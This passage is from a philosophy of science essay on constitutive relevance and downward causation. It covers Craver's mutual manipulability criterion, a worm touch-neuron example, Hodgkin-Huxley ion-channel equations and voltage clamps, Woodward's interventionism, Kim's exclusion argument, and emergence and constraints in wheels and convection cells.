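| 1 | Always | Both neurons firing together |
| 2 | Only when a researcher stimulates it | The touch neuron firing |
| 3 | When someone taps the worm | The second neuron firing |

A researcher happens to run each experiment in a different state:

- In state 1, the researcher taps the worm and silences the touch neuron, and the worm stays still. CR1i holds.
- In state 2, the researcher stimulates the touch neuron, and the worm backs up. CR1e holds.
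- In state 3, the researcher taps the worm, the touch neuron fires, and the worm backs up. CR2* holds.

The firing is the same throughout, so Matching holds as well. But the tap never moves the worm through the touch neuron. In state 1 the touch neuron was already firing before the tap, in state 2 the tap doesn't affect it, and in state 3 it fires but its firing makes no difference.

The example is contrived, but the problem could easily arise in practice, because different laboratories often do the three experiments years apart and on different animals. An easy remedy is to run all three experiments in the same state, since at least one of them would then fail, whichever state it was. Baumgartner and Casini recommend a more thorough standard test, which is to keep the background stable, hold the second neuron fixed so that the tap cannot act through it, and check whether the tap still affects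 the movement. The criterion therefore needs another condition, but the idea of betweenness can be kept.

### Parts that the experiments miss

Craver and colleagues present their four conditions as sufficient but not necessary, because some components can't meet them. For example, either of a person's two kidneys can regulate the concentration of the blood on its own. If a surgeon removes one, the other usually compensates, so the inhibiting experiment shows no effect even though both kidneys normally regulate the blood. The same may happen in the worm, since ALMR might compensate when ALML is silenced.

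Parallel parts cause more trouble for a rival criterion that Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel proposed in 2020. It requires an intervention that changes a part and the whole at the same time, while directly changing at most one behavior at each lower level. Kistler objects that interventions on organisms don't meet this condition. A harsh touch excites at least six kinds of neuron in the worm at once, and each neuron contains many channel molecules that change shape together. An electrode could excite a single neuron but would still affect many channels. The criterion also seems to apply only to the first neurons in a chain, because an intervention on the whole affects later ones only through earlier ones.

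Kistler thinks parallel pathways are a problem for causal betweenness too, because it describes a mechanism as a single chain. That seems unfair, since Craver and his co-authors say explicitly that the process can branch and rejoin, and a neuron on one of several branches is still between the tap and the movement.

Parts that never change are a harder case. The bottom bracket of a bicycle holds the spindle that joins the two pedal cranks. Without it, pedaling would not move the bicycle, and Craver and his co-authors count it as a component. But nobody can move a bicycle by stimulating the bracket, and pedaling does not change it. They say it still lies causally between the pedaling and the motion because it is part of an event that does.

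Baumgartner and Casini reply that being part of an event that happens between two others places the bracket between them only in time, not causally. The pedaling has no effect on the bracket, just as lighting a match has no effect on the oxygen that a forest fire needs. If components include anything the process depends on, then gravity, mild weather and the grip of the road become components of cycling. One could exclude these by requiring that a component be part of the bicycle, as Craver's 2007 account did. Baumgartner and Casini think this would bring back the source of the original trouble. I don't think it would, because the trouble came from intervening on a whole to change its parts, and requiring a component to be part of the bicycle doesn't involve such an intervention.

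Hmm.

### Ruling parts out

A good test should also identify parts that are not components. Craver's 2007 account did this with an example from brain scans. Blood flow in the brain rises during a mental task, but preventing the rise would not stop a person from doing the task, so Craver concluded that the rise is not part of the mechanism. Baumgartner and Casini point out that the new criterion can't support this conclusion, because when a part fails one of its conditions, nothing follows about whether it is a component. They note that some philosophers use the criterion to decide whether devices outside the body can be parts of a person's thinking, although it could only show that a device is a part, never that it isn't.

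The idea of betweenness is more useful here than the criterion. If being a component just is being causally between, then anything that is not causally between is not a component. A researcher who prevented the rise in blood flow, saw no effect on the task, and checked that nothing else had compensated would have good evidence that the rise is not causally between.

Baumgartner and Casini prefer their own theory, No De-Coupling, which puts fat-handed interventions to use. It defines a phenomenon's components as the members of a smallest set of parts such that every cause of the phenomenon also changes at least one part in the set. This must remain true however many further causes researchers discover. Both kidneys count as components, but the bicycle bracket does not. Şerban and Holm, in *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, also discuss the theory as an alternative to mutual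 manipulability.

The theory may do less well with the worm. Anything that makes the worm back up also changes its muscles, so the muscles alone seem to form a sufficient set, and adding the touch neuron ALML would make the set larger than necessary. A set without the muscles would miss some causes, because a researcher can alter the movement by acting on the muscles directly. The theory therefore seems to exclude ALML, which it should include.

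### Mechanisms with more than two levels

ALML's firing has its own components, such as channels that let ions through the cell's membrane. Kistler argues that causal betweenness can't make sense of such a hierarchy. If the worm's backing up is just a chain of neurons firing, and each firing is just a chain of channels opening, then the backing up is a long chain of channels opening. Repeating this step leads to a single chain at the lowest level, and "neuron" and "worm" become labels for parts of it. Kistler calls this nihilism about mechanisms. It fits badly with biologists' practice of tapping worms and recording from neurons. It also requires a lowest level, and there may not be one.

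But the neuron's firing is still real, even though it happens through a chain of channel openings. If the firing is identical to those organized events, it exists if they do. Betweenness also applies at each level separately, so a channel is a component of ALML's firing if it lies between ALML's own inputs and outputs. Researchers choose which inputs and outputs to study, but they have to discover what lies between them.

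Aizawa, in *The Confirmation of Non-Causal Dependencies*, replies to Kistler on a different point. Kistler's complaint about scientific practice counts against Craver and his co-authors only if they meant to describe how scientists actually work. They may have meant only to give conditions that would be sufficient if someone met them.

Kistler's alternative builds a model of the mechanism in two steps:

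1. For each candidate part, run the top-down and bottom-up experiments and record the causes and effects with their times. For ALML, the researcher taps the worm at t₁, records the neuron at t₂, and observes the movement at t₃.
2. Combine these small causal models into one, and add constitutive relations using facts about space and time. ALML is inside the worm, and its firing falls between the tap and the movement, so the model represents the firing as a component of the backing up.

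In the first step, Kistler wants each manipulation and measurement to be specific to a level. Kistler counts the tap as acting on the whole worm because the instrument is about as big as the worm's head, but size doesn't settle mechanistic level. The second step is more helpful because it makes clear that the experiments alone never reveal constitution. Researchers add constitution to the model because they also know where the parts are.

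### Whether only mediation is left

Statisticians call a variable a mediator when a cause has its effect partly or wholly through it. Craver and colleagues say that constitutive relevance amounts to a kind of causal mediation, and critics have taken this claim literally. Şerban argues in *Rethinking interlevel experiments* (2026) that they rescued the experiments by removing what was distinctive about constitution. Drawing on experiments on the action potential, the electrical spike by which a neuron signals, Şerban argues that results which meet the four conditions establish causal mediation and never require a constitutive interpretation. On this view, mechanistic explanations are powerful because of good methods for studying causes at many scales.

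Baumgartner and Casini reach a similar conclusion. They add that if the phenomenon is the relation between being tapped and backing up, a tap doesn't change it. Changing that relation would take something like rewiring the worm.

Şerban seems to be right about the experiments, but part-whole relations may still matter to the explanation. If a researcher cut the connection between the worm's touch neurons and its motor neurons and bridged the gap with a computer, the computer would mediate between the tap and the movement just as the missing neurons did, but it would not be part of the worm. An explanation of how the tap leads to the movement would have to include the computer. To explain what the worm itself contributes, we would also need to know which mediators are inside it, and knowing what mediates the effect isn't enough to tell us that.

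### Matched experiments in practice

A series of studies on how monkeys see motion may be the closest real counterpart to the worm experiments. Prychitko used these studies to illustrate an earlier version of the criterion, and Aizawa describes them in detail. The monkeys watched a field of dots and moved their eyes to report whether the dots were going up or down, while the researchers varied the percentage of dots that moved together.

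Newsome and Paré trained two monkeys until they could tell which way dots were moving when only about 1.8% of them moved together. After the researchers damaged part of MT, a visual area of the cortex, the monkeys needed 400–800% more of the dots to move together when the dots appeared on the side opposite the damage. Salzman and colleagues then stimulated groups of MT cells that prefer one direction, which biased the monkeys' reports toward that direction. Britten and colleagues recorded from single MT cells during the task and found that a single cell's responses could typically account for how well a monkey did.

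Together these studies are strong evidence that MT is a component of motion perception. But they meet Matching only loosely, because one team stimulated groups of cells and another recorded from single cells.

Aizawa objects that the criterion leaves out experiments that stay on one level. Researchers first had to train the monkeys and measure how their reports depended on the dots, and none of the later results would have made sense without this. Researchers do rely on such experiments, but CR2* already includes them, because it requires researchers to bring about the starting condition and check that the end condition follows.

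One of Aizawa's more telling examples is Horace Barlow's 1953 discovery of cells in the frog's retina that respond strongly to light at the center of their field and less when light also falls around it. Aizawa notes that Barlow took such cells to explain why a gray patch looks darker on a white background than on a black one. Barlow's argument was that the cells would explain this illusion, and he did not stimulate or silence them in anyone who was seeing it. Craver and his co-authors allow for other kinds of evidence, so this doesn't refute them, but it suggests that matched experiments are only one way scientists find components.

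### The tap without the other experiments

Often a researcher has only the top-down result, that ALML fires after the tap and the worm backs up. If ALML stays quiet when nobody taps the worm, the researcher can conclude that the tap made ALML fire. Craver and colleagues therefore call it a half-truth that such experiments are merely correlational. The experiments do reveal that the tap, not the worm's backing up, causes ALML to fire.

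The tap could have caused ALML's firing and the worm's movement by separate routes, just as a drop in air pressure both lowers a barometer's reading and brings a storm. The recording therefore does not show that the firing helped to move the worm. If ALML began to fire only after the worm had started to move, its firing did not start the movement. But even if ALML fired first, its firing may have had no effect on the movement.

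A part that doesn't respond to the tap may still matter, just as the bicycle bracket matters to cycling. To find out whether ALML contributes, the researcher has to interfere with it during a tap, and probably with ALMR as well, in case either neuron alone is enough.

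## Whether membrane voltage acts downward on ion channels

Ion channels are proteins in a neuron's membrane, each with a pore that lets certain ions (charged atoms) through. Many channels open or close when the voltage across the membrane changes. Ions flowing through the open channels change the voltage again. This loop produces the neuron's electrical spike, the action potential.

The voltage is a property of the membrane, and the channels are parts of it, so the first half of the loop, in which the voltage affects the channels, looks like a whole acting on its own parts. The biologist Denis Noble has described this effect as top-down causation, and Woodward, in *Downward Causation and Levels*, makes it the main example in a defense of the idea. The loop is an unusually good test case because physiologists studied its two halves separately and wrote equations for them.

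### How voltage and channels affect each other

Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*, treated the membrane of a giant nerve fiber as an electrical circuit. Current can charge the membrane, which stores charge as a capacitor does, or it can cross the membrane as moving ions. The total current per unit area is

I = C · dV/dt + GK · n⁴ · (V − VK) + GNa · m³h · (V − VNa) + GL · (V − VL)

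V is how far the membrane voltage is from its resting value, and C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The last three terms are the currents carried by potassium, by sodium, and by a small leak of other ions. GK and GNa are the membrane's maximum conductances for potassium and sodium, and GL is the constant conductance of the leak. VK, VNa and VL are the values of V at which each current would stop. The variables n, m and h run from 0 to 1 and determine how much of the maximum conductance is available at a given moment.

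This equation covers the effect of the channels on the voltage. If nobody supplies current from outside and the voltage is the same along the whole fiber, I is zero, so any flow of ions has to charge or discharge the membrane. The voltage affects the channels through n, m and h. For potassium, the equation is

dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn

Hodgkin and Huxley suggested that potassium can cross the membrane only where four similar particles are all in the right position. The proportion of particles in position is n, the others move in at rate α, particles move out at rate β, and n⁴ is the chance that all four are in place. They warned that this picture was probably wrong, since nobody knew what the membrane was made of, and they used the fourth power mainly because it fitted their measurements. Biologists later found that these potassium channels do have four similar subunits, each with a charged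 segment that moves when the voltage changes.

The rates depend only on the voltage at that moment. In units of one per millisecond, they are

α = 0.01(V + 10) / (exp[(V + 10)/10] − 1)

β = 0.125 exp(V/80)

The 1952 paper counts depolarization, which makes the inside of the cell less negative, as a negative V. At rest, V = 0, so α is about 0.058 and β is 0.125. The steady value of n is α/(α + β), or about 0.32. Suppose an experimenter suddenly depolarizes the membrane by 50 millivolts and keeps it there. With V = −50, α rises to about 0.407 and β falls to about 0.067, so the steady value of n becomes 0.86. It takes n about 2.1 milliseconds to move 63% of the way to this new value.

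| Time after the change | n | n⁴ | n⁴ compared with rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0.32 | 0.010 | 1 |
| 1 ms | 0.52 | 0.074 | 7 times |
| 2 ms | 0.65 | 0.178 | 17 times |
| 5 ms | 0.81 | 0.427 | 42 times |
| Eventually | 0.86 | 0.544 | 53 times |

If we read n⁴ as the proportion of open potassium channels, that proportion rises from about 1% to about 54%. In one fiber that Hodgkin and Huxley depolarized by 51 millivolts, the potassium conductance rose about 55-fold, from 0.24 to 13.27 thousandths of a mho (an old unit of conductance) per square centimeter. The close match is not an independent test of their formulas, because they used this fiber, among others, to choose them.

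### Setting the voltage from outside

In an undisturbed neuron, the voltage and the channels change together, and a recording of both would not show which affects which. Hodgkin and Huxley used a voltage clamp, which measures the voltage across the membrane and supplies whatever current keeps it at a value the experimenter chooses. The channels still open and ions still flow through them, but the clamp cancels their effect on the voltage. Once the voltage is steady (dV/dt = 0), the current the clamp supplies equals the current the ions carry.

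The voltage clamp is close to an ideal intervention. It overrides the usual causes of the voltage, including the channels, but the channels can still respond to the voltage. Experimenters can also act on the channels while the clamp holds the voltage fixed, for example by blocking sodium channels with tetrodotoxin.

Hodgkin and Huxley had two reasons to conclude that the channels respond to the voltage rather than the current. First, at a fixed depolarization, they could make the sodium current flow outward instead of inward by lowering the sodium concentration outside the fiber, and the current still seemed to rise and fall over the same time course. Second, returning the membrane to its normal voltage reduced the sodium or potassium conductance at any stage of the response.

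Hodgkin and Huxley found that a decrease of only 4 millivolts in the voltage across the membrane could multiply the sodium conductance by e, or about 2.7. If the conductance depended on the movement of a single electronic charge across the membrane, the same increase would take about 25 millivolts, so they concluded that some component of the membrane moves as though it carried about six charges. The voltage therefore affects the membrane's permeability by exerting an ordinary electrical force on charged parts of the membrane.

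### Woodward's conditions

For Woodward, a higher-level variable X is a downward cause of a lower-level variable Y if intervening on X changes Y in a regular way. The change is regular if, within some range of circumstances, the same value of X always leads to the same value of Y or to the same probability distribution over Y's values. The probabilistic case applies to ion channels because a single channel opens and closes at random, and the voltage affects only how likely it is to be open.

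Woodward insists that causes are variables, not things. A membrane and a channel are things, and only things have parts in the ordinary sense. Voltage and conductance are variables, and it is hard to see what it would mean for a channel's conductance to be "part" of a voltage. This distinction helps with membrane voltage, but it cannot settle every dispute about wholes and parts, since we can restate most of them using variables. In the tennis example, one variable could be whether Hal is playing and another how much glucose his muscle cells are using.

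The two variables must also be distinct. They pass Woodward's test, independent fixability, if any value of one could be set together with any value of the other. Lewis's example of speaking and speaking loudly fails because nobody can speak loudly without speaking. A particle's position and momentum pass, even though momentum is defined using the rate at which position changes. Voltage and conductance also pass, since experimenters can clamp one and alter the other.

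Rellihan (2024), in *Functionalism, interventionism, and higher-order causation*, argues that the test rules out mental causes if role functionalism, one of the most popular theories of mind, is true. Role functionalism identifies pain with being in some state that has certain typical causes and effects, such as avoiding whatever hurts. If avoidance is part of what makes a state pain, nobody can set pain to "present" and avoidance to "absent", so by this test pain cannot cause avoidance.

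In another respect the test seems too weak. A physiologist could in principle set Hal playing tennis while blocking the breakdown of glucose in one cell of his right arm, or stimulate the cell while he sits still. His playing and that cell's activity can therefore be fixed independently, although the cell's activity is normally part of his playing. Independent fixability fails only when we consider the playing together with all its components. Woodward calls the test a first pass, and it would need more work to exclude every case in which a whole seems to change one of its parts.

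Woodward's remaining condition, realization independence, excludes some of these cases. A higher-level cause must have the same effect however its lower-level details are arranged. If L describes those details, then for every arrangement l that gives the voltage v,

P(Y | do(V = v), do(L = l)) = P(Y | do(V = v))

Total cholesterol is a standard example of a variable that lacks a well-defined intervention. Suppose, as a simplification, that LDL cholesterol clogs arteries and HDL cholesterol helps to clear them. Raising total cholesterol could then harm or help, depending on which kind went up. Hal's playing has a similar problem as a cause of glucose use in his right arm, because he could play left-handed, and the cells in his right arm would then respond quite differently.

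Membrane voltage comes much closer to realization independence, because many arrangements of charge give the same voltage and the channels generally respond to all of them in the same way. There are exceptions, though. Lowering the calcium concentration outside a nerve fiber makes its channels open at smaller depolarizations, probably because calcium near the surface alters the electric field inside the membrane. The voltage between the two solutions can be the same at both calcium levels while the field acting on the channels differs. Woodward can treat the calcium level as part of the background, or require only that *nearly* all arrangements have the same effect, but the calcium effect shows that realization independence has to be checked by experiment.

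Whether a single voltage is enough also depends on what someone wants to explain. It is enough for the overall shape of an action potential, but not for the branching dendrites that receive a neuron's inputs. Voltage differs from place to place in the dendrites, so some models divide a neuron into as many as 1,000 compartments. Woodward also suspects that a higher-level cause must be something people could measure and manipulate as a unit, not a scattered collection of small facts, but doesn't know how to state this precisely.

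### The causal loop

If the voltage affects the channels and the channels affect the voltage, the voltage seems to be one of its own causes. Some critics think this rules out downward causation.

As with contraction and glycolysis in Hal's muscles, though, the loop consists of two one-way effects, and Woodward points out that experiments can separate them. Clamping the voltage leaves only its effect on the channels, while setting the conductances leaves only their effect on the voltage. Such loops are common in biology. A monkey's social rank, for example, affects its serotonin level, which in turn affects its rank. To separate these effects, a researcher could move a low-ranking monkey to a troop of smaller monkeys, where it would rise in rank, and measure its serotonin. The researcher could also raise its serotonin with a drug and observe its rank. But moving the monkey is a much cruder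 intervention than a voltage clamp, because a new troop changes many other things in its life.

A loop would be more worrying if each effect were instantaneous. Teaching material from the University of St Andrews explains why the conductance lags behind the voltage. After a sudden change in voltage, α and β take their new values immediately, but some closed channels open almost at once and others take much longer, so the total conductance climbs gradually. Woodward writes that the Hodgkin-Huxley model leaves this delay out, which seems to be a slip, because the equation for n describes it. In the model, the present voltage determines how *fast* n is changing, and the present value of n helps determine how fast the voltage is changing. Neither determines the other's present value, so the model avoids the vicious circle that Kim described.

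### What remains of the disagreement

Woodward agrees with Craver and Bechtel that a mechanism as a whole does not cause changes in its own parts. He thinks scientists who talk about downward causation mostly mean something else. This leaves open how much he disagrees with them about membrane voltage.

Craver and Bechtel's translation of top-down causation into ordinary causes and part-whole relations is easy here. The voltage consists in a separation of charge, with slightly more negative charge on one side of the membrane than on the other. This separation, which is not made of channels, pushes on charged segments of the channels. That is ordinary causation between two different things that both belong to the membrane.

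Membrane voltage and ion channels are not perfectly separate, since a channel's own charges contribute slightly to the voltage. Hodgkin and Huxley looked for a current from the movement of these charges and found none. They thought it could hardly exceed a few percent of the largest sodium current, and physiologists later detected it. The voltage clamp compensates for the charges' effect on the voltage, though.

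The channels relate differently to the action potential, which is the whole rise and fall of the voltage over a few milliseconds. Their opening is part of the mechanism that produces it. An early rise in voltage opens channels, and the ions that flow through them change the voltage further. This fits Krickel's view that an earlier stage of a process can affect parts that become active later, but it doesn't mean that the action potential as a whole opens the channels.

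The example causes more trouble for Craver's original criterion, mutual manipulability. A channel is part of the membrane, and changing either the channel or the voltage changes the other. The criterion therefore implies that the channels partly constitute the voltage. Woodward thinks this is a mistake and that the relation is causal in both directions. The clamp experiments support his view.

The remaining dispute is largely about the word "level". Woodward thinks that scientists use it in several ways and that no single account captures them all. Sometimes a higher level is whatever contains the things at a lower one, and sometimes it is a group of variables that can be explained in terms of one another with little lower-level detail, such as the temperature, pressure and volume of a gas. The voltage is above the channels in the first sense, because it is a property of the membrane that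 contains them. It is not above them on Craver and Bechtel's narrower definition, because the channels are not components of the voltage.

Norton (2022), in *The Metaphysics of Causation*, agrees with Woodward that interventionism supports downward causation, and also rejects the general rule that wholes cannot cause changes in their parts. On Norton's view, philosophers who call a process "causal" add no facts to what science has found, much as florists who call a plant a weed add nothing to botany. The label is useful when it picks out what people can manipulate. By that standard, calling membrane voltage a cause is useful.

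### Whether the charges do all the work

Nobody can change the voltage without moving charges. This suggests that the charges open the channels and that the voltage is just a summary of where they are. Baumgartner, in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, turns this kind of suspicion into an argument from Woodward's own definitions. Baumgartner's examples are decisions and the brain states they supervene on, but the argument also applies to voltage:

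1. The voltage supervenes on the arrangement of charges, so it cannot change unless they do.
2. The charges cause the channels to open. Supervenience is not causation, so this causal route does not pass through the voltage.
3. An ideal intervention on the voltage must be independent of every cause of the channels' opening that lies on such a route.
4. No such intervention is possible, so the voltage does not cause the channels to open.

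Leaving the charges out of the model would not help, because Woodward's original definition of an intervention takes account of every cause, whether or not a model includes it.

Woodward (2021), in *Downward Causation Defended*, replies that the argument depends on a misunderstanding of how interventions work when one variable supervenes on another. We should not have to hold the charges still while changing the voltage, just as someone studying the effect of a larger household budget doesn't have to raise the total while leaving every item the same. The argument is valid, but if we accept it we must also deny that a gas's temperature affects its pressure, which is a good reason to prefer Woodward's looser definition.

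Baumgartner then asks whether the revised theory supports downward causation or is merely compatible with it. The clamp experiments do not seem to answer this, because they would come out the same whether the voltage causes the channels to open or only the charges do. But experimenters can test whether rearranging the charges affects the channels when the voltage stays the same. If it does not, a more detailed description of the charges would explain nothing more about the channels. Woodward claims only that we lose nothing by naming the voltage as the cause in such a case, not that an explanation in terms of charges would be worse.

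Blanchard (2023), in *The causal efficacy of composites*, argues that relaxing the definition to let an intervention on a composite object change its parts too would attribute to the whole abilities that only some of its parts have. This is the opposite of the problem with requiring the parts to be held fixed, which leaves the whole with no effects of its own. For example, moving a granite block that contains one radioactive speck toward a Geiger counter makes the counter click, so the block's position counts as a cause, although the rest of the granite contributes nothing. Realization independence doesn't help, because the counter clicks however the other grains are arranged.

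This problem is less serious for voltage than for many other supposed downward causes. No single ion opens a channel the way the speck sets off the counter. The channel responds to the combined field of many charges, and the voltage measures that effect fairly well. Hal's playing is more like the granite block, because it includes his footwork, his grip and his view of the ball as well as the nerve signals that raise glucose use. An experimenter who changes a whole activity and finds a change in one part may be crediting the whole with the effect of a small piece of it.

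### Neurons that affect one another through electric fields

Neurons mostly communicate at synapses, where one cell releases chemicals that act on the next. But they can also affect one another through the electric fields they produce, which physiologists call ephaptic coupling. When current flows into or out of a neuron, it changes the voltage in the surrounding fluid. Membrane voltage is the difference in voltage between the inside and outside of a cell, so this changes the membrane voltage of nearby neurons and may open or close their channels.

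In a simplified model with uniform fluid, the voltage outside the cells at a given point is

Φ = (1/4πσ) · Σ (Iᵢ / rᵢ)

where Iᵢ is the current from source i, rᵢ is its distance from the point, and σ measures how well the fluid conducts. One neuron usually has a very small effect on another. When many neurons are active together, their contributions can add up, and even a shift of less than a millivolt can change when a neuron fires if it was already close to firing.

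Critics of mechanistic levels use ephaptic coupling as a counterexample to the rule that causes stay within a level. If we start from synapses, the natural hierarchy has networks at the top, then neurons, then channels and the other molecules inside them. But in ephaptic coupling, the combined activity of a group of neurons acts on channels in one neuron's membrane. If things that interact must be on the same level, the group and the channels share a level, though the first hierarchy put them two levels apart. Synaptic transmission and ephaptic coupling both help to explain the firing of neurons, so we cannot choose between the hierarchies just by saying what we want to explain.

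A defender of the rule that causes and effects must be on the same level could describe everything at the level of channels. Currents through channels in some neurons change the electric field, which affects channels in other neurons. But this would save the rule only by redefining the levels to fit the causes, and researchers could then no longer use it to predict which causes to expect.

Ephaptic coupling does not show that a group of neurons, acting as a whole, changes its own members. The field around a neuron includes a contribution from that neuron's own currents, but we can leave that contribution out. The rest of the effect comes from the other neurons, which are not parts of the neuron they affect.

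## Whether wheels, convection cells and body clocks constrain their own parts

The neuroscientist Roger Sperry thought that conscious experience directs nerve impulses much as an eddy carries drops of water. He also compared the impulses to the atoms of a wheel rolling downhill, which have to move with the wheel whether they "happen to like it or not".

Membrane voltage was a fairly easy case because the voltage isn't made of ion channels. But a wheel's rolling consists of the movements of its molecules, so Sperry's claim is about a whole acting on its own parts. Some philosophers defend a milder claim, that a whole constrains its parts without pushing them. Their examples include convection cells and the body's daily clock.

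### The rolling wheel

In *Making Sense of Emergence*, Kim calls downward causation "reflexive" when a whole affects its own constituents, as Sperry thought a wheel does. A falling vase that scatters air molecules doesn't qualify, because the molecules aren't parts of the vase.

Kim objects that simultaneous causation between levels would be circular. This objection applies if the wheel's rolling at noon is supposed to make one of its molecules move forward at noon. It assumes that an object can use a power only if it already has the property that gives it the power, so a molecule that is only now acquiring its forward motion can't yet contribute to the rolling. Kim accepts that the rolling can affect where the molecule is a second later but finds this unremarkable, since a person who walks to the kitchen moves all of their organs there in the same sense.

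Ordinary mechanics explains the path of each molecule. If the wheel's center moves at speed v, a molecule at the bottom of the rim is momentarily at rest and one at the top moves at 2v. Gravity pulls on every molecule, the ground pushes on the ones that touch it, and chemical bonds pass these forces on to the rest. The things next to each molecule carry it along, as happens with the hotdogs in Ignatius's cart.

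*Examples of downward causation?*, a discussion on a philosophy blog, quotes a summary of Sperry's argument that gravity's pull on single molecules can't explain why a wheel rolls, because the wheel rolls only if it has the right shape. If someone ground a wooden wheel into sawdust, its molecules would stay where they were. But the wheel's shape is an arrangement of its molecules, not a further thing that acts on them. The philosopher John Heil, quoted in *Mental Causation and Metaphysical Gloss*, thinks that when we explain the particles' motion by the wheel's rolling, we refer to all their interactions at once and don't introduce a new kind of causation.

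### Weak and strong emergence

Sperry called the properties that govern nerve impulses emergent. Wilson (2024), in *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence*, treats emergence as a combination of dependence and autonomy. An emergent thing depends on its parts at each moment, but it is distinct from them and has effects of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* gives the example of a tornado, which depends on the dust and debris in it but not on any particular bits of them, and which people can understand quite well without knowing particle physics.

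Emergence can be weak or strong:

- A weakly emergent property has no fundamentally new powers. Every physical effect it has also has a purely physical cause.
- A strongly emergent property has powers that the parts and their arrangement lack, so its presence can make the parts behave in ways that physical causes alone would not produce.

A wheel's rolling would be strongly emergent only if its molecules did something that ordinary physics can't explain. Nobody has observed this, so rolling is at most weakly emergent. Kim suggests that early emergentists such as C. Lloyd Morgan would have rejected the example anyway, because the wheel and its molecules have the same kind of property, motion. Morgan was thinking of life, and wrote that physical events run a different course when life is present. Such views lost support soon after 1925, as quantum chemistry and molecular biochemistry closed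 gaps between the sciences. Wilson finds most current arguments for strong emergence unsuccessful, but makes an exception for free will.

Scientists often use the word "emergent" more loosely. In *Emergence*, McKenzie (2025) calls any property emergent if a whole has it and its individual parts lack it, such as the shininess of gold. A wheel's roundness is emergent in this sense, but it doesn't follow that the roundness acts on the wheel's molecules.

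### Kim's exclusion argument

Kim argues that emergent properties would have nothing left to do. Suppose that a pain, M, makes someone pull a hand off a hot stove. M depends on a brain state, P, and the effect is a set of nerve signals to the arm, P*. The following claims cannot all be true:

1. Distinctness: M is not identical to P or to any other physical state.
2. Efficacy: M is a sufficient cause of P*.
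3. Closure: if P* has a cause, it has a sufficient physical cause, which here is P.
4. Exclusion: no event has more than one sufficient cause unless it is overdetermined, as a death is when two bullets reach the heart at once.
5. No overdetermination: pains and brain states are not like the two bullets.

Distinctness, efficacy and closure together imply that P* has two sufficient causes. It then follows from exclusion that P* is overdetermined, which contradicts the last claim. *Kim on Causal Exclusion* quotes a 1996 statement of the exclusion principle in which Kim also applies it to causal explanations.

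Kim thinks that anyone who brings about a higher-level property must do it by bringing about its base, because a base and an earlier cause compete to explain the same thing. A sculptor makes a block of marble beautiful by giving it a certain shape, and likewise a pain could cause distress only by causing the brain state on which the distress depends. On this view, saying that pains cause only other mental states doesn't avoid downward causation. In *Does Same-Level Causation Entail Downward Causation?*, Campbell (2015) disputes Kim's reasoning, arguing that a base and an earlier cause don't compete.

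One could give up the claim that pains have effects. The emergentist Samuel Alexander thought that something that has no effects "might as well, and undoubtedly would in time be abolished".

Strong emergentists reject closure, so they can say that the nerve signals occur only because the pain adds something to the brain state. Kim has a version of the argument that doesn't mention closure. The brain state guarantees the pain, and the pain guarantees the nerve signals, so the brain state guarantees the nerve signals and therefore counts as their cause. The last step seems doubtful, because one event can guarantee another without causing it, as a perfectly reliable barometer's reading might guarantee a storm. If the brain state leads to the nerve signals only through the pain, the pain still seems to cause them. Kim replies that the three don't form a causal chain because emergence isn't causation,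 but a strong emergentist may not need a causal chain, only for the nerve signals to depend on the pain. The more serious problem for strong emergentists is evidence, since they need cases in which physical causes aren't enough to produce the effect.

Weak emergentists keep closure and reject exclusion. On Wilson's view, a weakly emergent property has some of the very same powers as its base, but not all of them. The pain and the brain state can then both cause the nerve signals without overdetermining them, because they do so through a single power. Bennett (2024), in *Emergence, Exclusion, and the Proper Subset of Powers Strategy*, argues that this solution has more drawbacks than it appears to. One difficulty is that Wilson uses "power" merely as shorthand for what a property contributes to an effect, so it is not obvious what makes two properties' contributions literally the same contribution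 rather than two that always occur together.

For the wheel, the easiest reply is to deny that its rolling is distinct from the organized motion of its molecules. If they are the same, there aren't two competing causes. Kim agrees that reducing a property to its base restores its causal powers, but adds that the property then no longer belongs to a higher level. We could still speak of downward causation when we describe a cause in higher-level terms and its effect in lower-level ones. The wheel still has causal power because its base is the whole arrangement of molecules, which can flatten a fence even though no single molecule can.

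### Constraints

Bechtel (2017), in *Explicating Top-Down Causation Using Networks and Dynamics*, admits that the tennis example left a question open. He and Craver had explained the change in Hal's muscle cells by causes among Hal's parts, which made it unclear why anyone should treat Hal's playing as more than a collection of small events. Bechtel tries to answer it with the idea of a constraint, from mechanics.

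A constraint reduces the number of ways things can move. Specifying the position of every molecule in a heap of sawdust takes three numbers per molecule. A rigid wheel that rolls straight ahead without slipping travels a distance x = rθ, where r is its radius and θ is the angle through which it has turned. Anyone who knows where the wheel's molecules started can work out where each one is from θ alone (ignoring heat vibrations).

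The claim that constraints narrow what parts can do without supplying a further force can mislead. Suppose a marble of mass m slides without friction down a slope at angle φ. It accelerates at g sin φ, where g is the acceleration of free fall. A physicist can calculate this by treating the slope as a limit on where the marble can go, without mentioning the force the slope exerts. But the slope does push on the marble, with a force of mg cos φ, which cancels the part of gravity that would otherwise take the marble through the surface. The constraint adds no force beyond those the slope's atoms already exert.

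Winning and Bechtel (2018), in *Rethinking Causality in Biological and Neural Mechanisms*, argue that constraints also give things their causal powers. In an example they borrow from Cliff Hooker, a skeleton limits how limbs can bend and so lets muscles work them as levers. Proteins similarly owe their abilities to the bonds that hold them in shape. Winning and Bechtel note that Alicia Juarrero has also grounded causal powers in constraints, as have Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio. Bechtel counts Moreno and Mossio among the theorists who apply the idea to whole organisms, which channel energy into building the structures that channel it. Bechtel and Bich, in *Organisms Need Mechanisms; Mechanisms Need Organisms*, describe mechanisms as sets of constraints on the flow of energy and say that other mechanisms can adjust some of these constraints.

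These accounts explain well why organization matters, but they leave open whether a whole ever constrains its own parts, because a skeleton is only part of an animal.

### The convection cell

If a shallow layer of fluid is slightly warmer at the bottom than at the top, heat passes through it without any overall flow. Above a certain temperature difference, warm fluid rises, cools and sinks again in a regular pattern of Bénard cells. The threshold depends on the Rayleigh number,

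Ra = gαΔT d³ / (νκ)

where α measures how much the fluid expands when it warms, ΔT is the temperature difference, d is the depth, ν measures the fluid's resistance to flow, and κ measures how fast heat spreads through it. Between two rigid plates, convection starts when Ra exceeds about 1,708, and each cell is then about as wide as the layer is deep. Doubling the depth multiplies Ra by eight, so an eighth of the temperature difference is enough.

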